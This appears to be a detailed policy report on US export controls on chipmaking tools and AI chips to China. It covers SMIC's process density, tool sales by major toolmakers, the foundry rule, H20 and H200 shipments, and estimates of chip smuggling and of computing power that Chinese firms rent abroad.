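SMIC has already exceeded the density of an older TSMC process that uses EUV, so a ban on EUV does not set a hard limit at 7 nanometres. But SMIC's N+3 process has only half the density of TSMC's N3P, and even N+5 would be much less dense than N3P.

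Density also leaves out energy use. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster than the main core in Huawei's phone processor and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Part of this difference comes from Apple's better core design rather than from the controls.

### What the rules cover

The United States has country-wide controls on some types of chipmaking tool, which cover every buyer in China. It also controls sales of almost any American equipment to particular buyers, such as factories that make advanced chips. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, counts more than three dozen types of tool under country-wide controls. Factories need these tools only for advanced chips, which for logic chips means 16/14 nanometres and below.

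| Item | Rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | No sales to China | No known sales |
| Newer immersion DUV machines (ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) | Country-wide Dutch restrictions since late 2023 | Chinese factories keep the machines they bought earlier |
| Older immersion DUV machines (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | Restrictions only for certain advanced factories | Other Chinese factories can buy them |
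| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Country-wide for tools specific to advanced chips; by factory for most others | Many tools suit both old and new processes |
| Parts and servicing | Licences for some parts, and for Americans who service advanced factories | Weaker limits on Dutch and Japanese companies |
| HBM | Country-wide licence requirement since December 2024 | Smuggling and earlier stockpiles |

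The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools. A foreign machine can now need an American licence because it contains a chip made with American technology, as almost every complex machine does. The rule now covers tools made in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, even when a Dutch or Japanese company owns the factory.

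The rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Both have country-wide controls similar to the American ones. They also restrict some sales to particular Chinese factories, but neither completely bans its companies from supplying tools and services to the companies that the United States has listed.

Controls on particular factories are easier to avoid than country-wide ones. A Chinese group can buy tools through a company that Washington has not listed yet, or move them from an older production line to an advanced one. The suspended Affiliates Rule would close part of this gap, but it would not cover companies that cooperate without shared ownership.

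This gap also affects memory. The House Select Committee classes CXMT, China's main hope for domestic HBM, as a restricted company, but its sister company Changxin Jidian was unrestricted, and all five leading toolmakers sold to it. The tool controls make it harder for CXMT to replace the foreign HBM that the HBM controls cut off.

### Chinese purchases of tools

The House Select Committee collected sales data from five toolmakers that together have about 80% to 85% of the world market. Chinese customers bought $38 billion of tools and services from them in 2024. That was 39% of the companies' revenue, and 66% more than they spent in 2022.

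The table breaks down the 2024 total. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives the percentages for ASML, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. The remaining percentage and the dollar figures for revenue from China follow from the committee's totals and shares. ASML's dollar figure is the roughest.

| Toolmaker | Revenue from China | Share of its revenue | Sales to companies already under restriction |
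|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | $12 billion | 36% | $2,980 million |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | $5.8 billion | 44% | $1,230 million |
| Lam Research (US) | $6.3 billion | 42% | About $440 million |
| Applied Materials and KLA (US) | $14 billion | 36% for Applied Materials | About $350 million |

The last column shows how uneven the controls are. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to customers already under restriction fell by 56%, while those of the two foreign companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron, more than tripled. These sales didn't necessarily break the law. The committee calls a company "restricted" if it is on any of three American lists, including one that limits only investment, and American rules usually don't bind the two foreign companies.

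From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million. Over the same period, its sales to companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025, many of them only that winter, rose by $2 billion. The committee thinks these newer customers were taking over the work of the older ones.

BIS also allowed many sales to SMIC. Between 2021 and 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or returned. Under its 2020 policy, BIS applied a presumption of denial only to tools that a factory needs specifically to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. The committee thinks the approved tools were very likely not advanced, so the approval rate is weak evidence of SMIC's access to the best machines.

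ASML's sales give the clearest comparison between country-wide controls and controls on specific factories. Orders from China for the NXT:2050i and 2100i dropped to zero in 2024 because of country-wide restrictions. Orders for the older 1980i, which was restricted only for certain factories, nearly tripled. The 1980i can make 7-nanometre chips with multiple patterning, but it is also useful for 28-nanometre chips, so the increase does not prove that buyers diverted the machines to advanced production.

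| Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV and other older types | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China bought 59% of ASML's lithography machines in 2024 but accounted for only 36% of its revenue, because EUV machines cost far more and all went to other countries. Neither figure measures China's capacity to make AI chips, since many of the machines it bought went to factories that make older kinds of chip.

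The committee concludes that country-wide controls work better than lists of companies, and recommends extending them to every tool that can process standard 300-millimetre wafers. The committee strongly favours tighter controls, and outsiders can't check the companies' confidential data, but the ASML orders support its conclusion.

### The foundry rule

Tool controls would matter much less if Huawei could have its chips made in Taiwan. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. At two dies per chip and an 80% packaging yield, the 2.9 million dies it received would be enough for about 1.2 million Ascend 910Cs. Those chips would have as much computing power as roughly 930,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

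Foundries had to judge from a customer's description whether a chip needed a licence. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told them to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. This was not enough, according to BIS (2025), because some chips with fewer transistors still exceed the performance limit, and a customer can order a smaller die and have another company combine several in one package. Contracts may also prevent a foundry from inspecting the design.

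The January 2025 foundry rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. It presumes that any logic chip from an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip, which needs a licence for export anywhere in the world. A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the chip.
- The designer qualifies as "authorized", which requires headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and information that the foundry passes to BIS.

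The third route was meant to narrow in April 2026, when designers would also have to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that designers lose their authorized status 180 days after they apply, even if their application is still pending.

In November 2026 BIS tightened the rule for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, some ways to overcome the presumption now depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. The Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reports that BIS sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. ETNews also reports concern that the rule hurts allies because Samsung's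 foundry and Korean packaging firms lose business.

### The packaging tools left uncontrolled

Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limited transistor density by stacking one layer of logic on top of another. This requires hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads on two pieces of silicon directly, without solder. An appendix by Epoch AI lists the tools for each step:

| Step | Under American export controls? |
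|---|---|
| Etching vertical channels through the silicon | Partly: Lam's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Filling the channels with metal | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | To a limited extent |
| Cutting wafers into dies | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | No |
| Bonding one wafer to another | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | No |

Most of the tools for a two-layer chip are therefore available, and sales figures suggest that Chinese companies are buying them. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in machines for bonding dies to wafers, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, since Besi's figures cover more than AI chips.

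Access to bonding tools doesn't solve the yield problem. A stack made by bonding two wafers works only if both of its dies work. At a 70% yield, about half of the stacks work, but at the 35% yield in the previous section's Ascend 950 example, only 12% do. A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, and export controls don't cover the machines for that either. Some stacks would still fail during bonding, and the chip design would have to remove heat from two layers of logic. Huawei plans to use stacking in phone chips first and does not expect it in an Ascend chip until 2030.

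### Separating the causes

McGuire (2025) told Congress that controls on chipmaking tools and advanced chips are among America's most powerful instruments in its technological competition with China. Testing the claim about tool controls requires estimating what SMIC would have built without them.

A simple way to estimate the effect of the controls is to assume that SMIC would otherwise have stayed as far behind TSMC as it was before October 2022. According to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*, TSMC introduced its 7-nanometre process in 2018 and SMIC followed in 2021. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020 and at 3 nanometres in late 2022. With the same three-year lag, SMIC would have reached 5 nanometres in 2023 and 3 nanometres around the end of 2025, and its transistors could now be almost twice as dense as they are.

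That estimate probably overstates what SMIC would have achieved without the controls, because each new process is harder than the last. Intel fell years behind schedule at 10 nanometres even though it could buy any tool it wanted. A more cautious estimate is that, without the controls, SMIC would have a process like TSMC's N5 by 2026, with about 22% more transistors per square millimetre than N+3. The controls' effect on density so far is therefore likely to be between 22% and a factor of two. EUV would also have made production simpler and cheaper.

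The starting lag of three years also arose under restrictions, since China could not buy EUV machines in 2021 either. But TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* notes that TSMC and Intel both made 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so the lack of it does not explain why SMIC reached 7 nanometres late. It does help explain SMIC's slow progress since.

Comparing advanced and older chips within China gives better evidence that the controls limit output. Factories making both kinds had state support and Chinese engineers, but only the advanced ones faced strict tool controls. The House Select Committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic had grown little since 2020, while its share of older chips kept rising. Advanced production would probably have grown more slowly anyway because it is harder, so the controls may not account for the whole difference.

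Losing TSMC affected Huawei faster than the tool controls did. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and had TSMC make it. He says that after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and that its 2024 chip was substantially worse. Huawei had already designed a leading chip, so a lack of design skill can't explain the setback. The tool controls have since made it harder for SMIC to replace TSMC.

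HBM is the largest part of the current gap in output. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's 2026 production with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power for each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives a gap of almost 200 to one. Because these factors multiply, logarithms are a reasonable way to divide the gap between them:

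HBM's share of the gap = ln(73) ÷ ln(73 × 2.7) = 81%

For 2028, Epoch AI expects factors of 11 for HBM and 9 for the chips themselves, which would put HBM's share at 52%. The rest comes from the chips, mainly because SMIC's process is less advanced. Tool controls affect both parts, since they also make it harder for CXMT to produce HBM. But CXMT started years after its Korean rivals, so some of the HBM shortage would exist even without controls.

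The scarcest input limits output, so no control accounts for a fixed share of the total effect. The table shows what would probably happen if Washington and its allies lifted one restriction and kept the others.

| Restriction lifted | Effect within a year | Effect after several years |
|---|---|---|
| Tool controls | Small, because factories take time to equip | Large: denser logic and more Chinese HBM |
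| HBM controls | Possibly large, if SMIC has spare capacity | SMIC's capacity and process become the main limits |
| Ban on using TSMC | Better chips, but still little HBM for them | Chinese HBM production sets the pace |

The second row has the widest range. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could make enough logic dies for five million 910Cs in 2026. With unlimited HBM and packaging, those chips would equal about four million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. If yields are low and the smaller estimate of SMIC's capacity is correct, extra HBM would add little. If Patel and colleagues are right about SMIC's capacity, the tool controls are limiting the quality of Huawei's logic dies much more than their number.

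### Signs that the controls are failing

Rising yields would be an early sign that SMIC is overcoming the disadvantage of multiple patterning, but an assessor has to correct for die size. In the previous section's example, Huawei raised its yield from 18% to 35% just by using smaller dies. Converting a reported yield into a defect density makes this correction. A 50% yield on a 665-square-millimetre die would imply about 0.10 defects per square centimetre, compared with 0.26 in that example. An improvement that large in several companies' AI chips would suggest that SMIC had overcome much of the disadvantage. A high yield on a single phone chip would be weaker evidence because the die is small. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* still lists low yields at SMIC as a threat to Cambricon's plans.

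A new node name such as N+4 would prove little until someone had measured the chip and Huawei was selling AI chips from that process in volume. Density claims can also mislead, because Huawei divides the number of transistors in all layers by the package's footprint. It reports a rise from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, but most of that rise comes from stacking, so it should not count as a new process node.

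If China buys fewer foreign chipmaking tools and its advanced chip output stalls, the controls are probably working. If that output keeps rising, Chinese factories may be using domestic tools or machines they stockpiled earlier. ASML expected China's share of its machine sales to fall to a little over 25% in 2025, but that alone doesn't show which is happening, because the share could fall simply because customers elsewhere were buying more.

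Controls on particular factories would be less effective if SMIC's methods spread to other companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the foundry group Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction. Washington can add more companies to its lists, but the new factories may already have their tools by then. Large orders for etching, deposition and immersion machines would be a warning sign if they came from companies with no record of making advanced chips.

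If HBM prices fell much faster in China than elsewhere, that would suggest the memory controls were failing. A fall in prices everywhere could mean only that the worldwide shortage had eased.

Of these signs, toolmakers' orders would appear first, followed by deliveries, yields and finally finished chips. Because production takes eight months, a machine that SMIC starts using in January cannot add to the supply of finished Ascends before September.

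## Counting the American chips that reach China

An estimate of Chinese output leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies import. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips alone at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. Other American chips arrive legally, either under licence or because they are too weak to need one. The count of imports should exclude smuggled memory, which is already part of Huawei's output.

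### The H20

Nvidia introduced the H20, its cut-down chip for China, in 2024. By April 2025, when BIS began to require a licence for it, China had imported almost $18 billion worth. Epoch AI calculates that these chips had the computing power of only about 220,000 H100s. Each H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, so China must have imported at least 1.3 million H20s.

Washington reopened chip sales to China in the summer of 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports. In December, McGuire wrote that the restrictions were almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better American chips. He thought it less likely that Beijing was unaware of how short of computing power its companies were. The negotiating theory looks weaker now because Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington approved the much better H200, though it may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

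### The H200

The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, since its TPP is the same as the H100's 15,832. To get a case-by-case review, BIS requires an exporter to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American customers;
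- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own users to keep out unauthorised ones;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The US Treasury collects its 25% as a tariff when they enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

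The cap alone would have ruled out McGuire's scenario of three million H200s in 2026, which he published before the rule existed. Nvidia would first have had to ship six million H200s to American customers, more than the 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds that Epoch AI expects it to make this year. Including earlier years would not have been enough. On McGuire's figures, Nvidia made about 2.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 900,000 Hopper chips, the H200's generation, in 2025. Even if all of those had been H200s for American customers, the cap would have started at about 1.6 million.

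Actual deliveries were far smaller. The table combines figures from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, with an estimate by Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

| Measure | H200s |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3,000,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
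| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Entered mainland China by November 2026 | About 40,000 |

American licences were not the main obstacle, since Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to the newsletter AI Central. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. That month Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers for training AI models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Several large internet companies then received about 10,000 H200s each. In McGuire's scenario, four companies would have received 750,000 each, enough to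 build a data centre three times as powerful as the largest then in operation.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or 2.2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

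This $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with the reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, it would have received only $4,000 for each. An H200 in a complete server cost about $37,000 on China's unofficial market a year earlier. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips, and at half that price, about 130,000. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the reported stock is too high. If the report is right, Beijing could quickly add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei is expected to produce in all of 2026.

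AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American limits and are worth over $35 billion at list price. McGuire puts the American limit at about a ninth of the H200's processing power. If that limit applies to these cards, three million of them would add at most about 330,000 H100-equivalents. The total could be higher, because American rules treat some graphics cards more leniently than data-centre chips. An assessor should not count the cards until there is evidence of deliveries.

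### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. Dubitsky (2026) calls this a lie in *Nvidia*. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes an estimate by the advisory firm Hutong Research that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. The figures can largely be reconciled because they cover different periods and probably different products.

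The 95% share is from before the controls, while the 55% share covers all of 2025, including the months after H20 sales stopped. If Nvidia made 95% of sales until mid-April and none afterwards, customers would have had to make 58% of the year's purchases by then for its annual share to reach 55%. That is possible if they stocked up before the ban. Hutong may also have counted later H20 deliveries, permitted graphics cards or smuggled chips.

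Nvidia's share of the Chinese market also depends on whether it is measured by number of chips or by computing power. If Chinese companies bought 55 of Nvidia's H20s and 45 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, Nvidia would have 55% of the market by number of chips but only about 20% by computing power. The 55% figure can therefore be consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power.

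"Zero" is accurate only for official sales of data-centre chips in certain months. Nvidia earned nothing from the H200 in China up to April 2026, earned $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, and then stopped shipping again. Chinese companies used Nvidia chips throughout, because they kept the ones they already had and also used smuggled and rented ones.

People sometimes confuse China's share of Nvidia's revenue with Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* says China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from about 22% before the controls to 13%. Over the same period, Singapore's share more than doubled to nearly 18%, although few companies use the chips there. This could be a sign of smuggling, but sales figures by country don't show where the chips ended up.

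### Court cases and missing chips

One way to estimate smuggling is to add up the chips in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI found 12 such cases from 2024 and 2025.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Under investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore |
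| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Eight others | About 17,000 | About 17,000 | Various |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the computing power, but neither case is proven. US prosecutors accuse employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI infers from its wording that at least half of the total did. Grunewald also notes that the servers, which reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

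Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Anywhere from none to all of the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at first may have gone to China.

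To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI corrects for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody discovered:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

A simplified version counts three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the others, which gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Taking off another 20% for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. The result then depends mainly on the detection rate:

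| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full model of these cases gives a median of 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. If none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, the middle row of the table would fall to about 435,000. Raising the detection rate from 25% to 35% would have the same effect. The detection rate is mostly a guess, which Epoch AI bases partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

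A single new case can also change the count. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. That is roughly half of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates all smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. It is unclear how many of these chips are already counted in the Megaspeed case or others, so adding them to the table could count some twice.

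### Interviews and market checks

Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so reporters and researchers can ask sellers what they have. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found almost 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of chips that entered China in three months of 2025 (Wu and Olcott, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*).

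Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, following a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each typically selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The two low figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the two high ones give 1.8 million. The true total is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the width of the range shows that a seller count is of little use without good data on sales. Epoch AI also adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports without these sellers. Its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

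CNAS (2025) also looked at stock, finding 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' reported stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. Stock also differs from annual sales, because a seller may restock many times a year or never sell what it has.

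Prices indicate whether smuggling is keeping up with demand. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. AsiaOne also quotes more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips. Smugglers were clearly not meeting demand, but prices alone can't show whether they were bringing in fewer chips or demand had grown faster than supply.

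Chinese records can identify some final users. The research group C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, used government records to identify universities and research institutions that probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Such records are good evidence that particular buyers have the chips, but few private companies publish their purchases.

### Supply-chain reconciliation

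SemiAnalysis compares the number of AI chips that leave factories with the number installed in data centres outside China, and concludes that many of the missing chips went to China. In November 2026 it estimated that China had more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips (*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). This figure excludes chips like the H20 that Nvidia designed to fit American rules. SemiAnalysis does not say which years the figure covers, but it is probably a running total.

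This method can detect smuggling that no court or reporter has discovered. But it subtracts one very large number from another, so small errors matter. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and a 3% error would be about 690,000, more than Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling through 2025. Chips in storage or waiting for electricity, like some of CoreWeave's at the end of 2025, can also look like missing chips. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check how it handles these problems.

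The number of H100-equivalents that 1.5 gigawatts can power depends on the chips and on what the power figure includes. The next table is based on the assumption that the figure covers chips, servers and networks but not cooling. The H100 estimate uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network. The B200 estimate uses the 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt at CoreWeave's Norwegian site.

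| Chips in the 1.5 gigawatts | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All H100s or H200s | 710 | 1.1 million |
| Half the power to each kind | 960 | 1.4 million |
| All B200s | 1,210 | 1.8 million |

If SemiAnalysis included cooling and other building loads equal to a quarter of the equipment's power, all three totals would fall by a fifth.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the same 1.5 gigawatts into "up to 1.5 million" chips. That assumes one kilowatt per chip, which leaves too little power for servers and networks. Each B200 at the Norwegian site takes about two kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 730,000. Treating the 1.5 million chips as B200s, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, would give about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, twice the highest total in the table.

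### Mismatched trade statistics

Customs data provide another check, because the exporting and importing governments should both record the same shipment. In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis reports that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China.

Most of this ratio could come from a difference in how China and Taiwan record trade. China lists the country where goods were made, whereas Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which don't need a licence. If Taiwan shipped $10 million of these directly to China and another $740 million worth reached China through other countries, China would record 75 times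 as much as Taiwan even if every server was legal.

The average value per server is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divide the value of shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and get $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must have been AI servers. The average rose sharply in 2026, and they estimate that at least $11 billion of AI chips reached China this way that year. Some of these shipments may have been legal, since a server's price doesn't show whether it had a licence.

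At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. That would be 220,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were all H200s and 550,000 if they were all B200s. The real total could be higher because public statistics miss some shipments. SemiAnalysis believes the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar but smaller estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap could again come from recording differences, for instance if servers made in Malaysia reached China through another country.

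### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Method | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Market checks | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS's estimate, extended | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Cases and market checks | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| SemiAnalysis | Trade statistics | 2026 | 220,000 to 550,000, converted from $11 billion |
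| SemiAnalysis | Supply-chain reconciliation | Probably all years | 1.1 to 1.8 million, converted from 1.5 gigawatts |

These sources agree more closely than their headlines suggest. Adding the 2026 trade estimate to Epoch AI's median through 2025 gives 0.9 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which overlaps with the bottom of the supply-chain range. If smuggled chips totaled 1.8 million, then probably either Epoch AI's median is too low or the trade data omit a large share of the 2026 shipments.

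The five estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's work, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for its market checks. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes the chips are more powerful. Their chip counts are closer, at 466,000 and 378,000 respectively.

### Adding imports to Chinese output

Chinese factories will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to the estimate derived from Epoch AI's figures. The table adds the chips that reached China during the year, using the trade data to estimate smuggling.

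| Source of new computing power in 2026 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Licensed H200s | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 220,000 | 550,000 |
| Total | 1,360,000 | 1,690,000 |

Counting only Chinese output would therefore miss between a fifth and a third of the new computing power inside China. Including imports raises China's total from just under 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output to between 6% and 7%. The RTX cards would raise the total further if they arrived, but even another 330,000 H100-equivalents would leave it below 9%.

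Imports could change much faster than Chinese production. SemiAnalysis relays a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which could cut smuggling sharply in 2027. But if Beijing let in the chips already in Hong Kong, they would more than replace a year of smuggling at the 2026 rate.

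## Counting the computing power Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, many of them in South-east Asia, and use the chips over the internet. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, that foreign data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Counting only the chips in China therefore understates how much computing power these firms can use.

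### Why renting was lawful

American export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology change hands or cross a border. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it took the same view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing, even though sending that company the same chips would have required a licence. A data-centre executive in Singapore quoted by TechSpot called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware.

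Renters could still break American law in other ways. The Chinese magazine Caijing, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), lists three: renting controlled chips without permission while on the Entity List or a sanctions list, hiding the real customer behind a shell company, and moving the chips to China. It also reports that many Chinese AI companies compromised by training their models abroad and running them at home. Chinese chips are worst at training, so rented chips matter more for new Chinese models than their share of total computing power suggests.

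In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its models on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand, and called this a way round the export controls. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas. Under the 2009 opinion, renting the Thai chips would have been lawful if the data centre had bought them lawfully and Moonshot had not hidden its identity. Morrison Foerster note that BIS now makes "contestable" assertions about whether such earlier arrangements were legal, so some past rentals may carry more legal risk than the companies assumed.

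### Estimates of the rented total

No government publishes a figure for rented computing power, and the private estimates use different methods.

| Source | Rented (H100-equivalents) | Total available to Chinese firms | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutong Research | Not given | Not given | About 30% |
| ChinaTalk | About 1 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| IFP, end of 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
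| IFP, end of 2027, without the new rule | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

The total in the second row comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The rented figure comes from a ChinaTalk simulation cited in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is the total for all sources and is easily confused with the 2.8 million that the Institute for Progress (IFP) projects for rentals alone.

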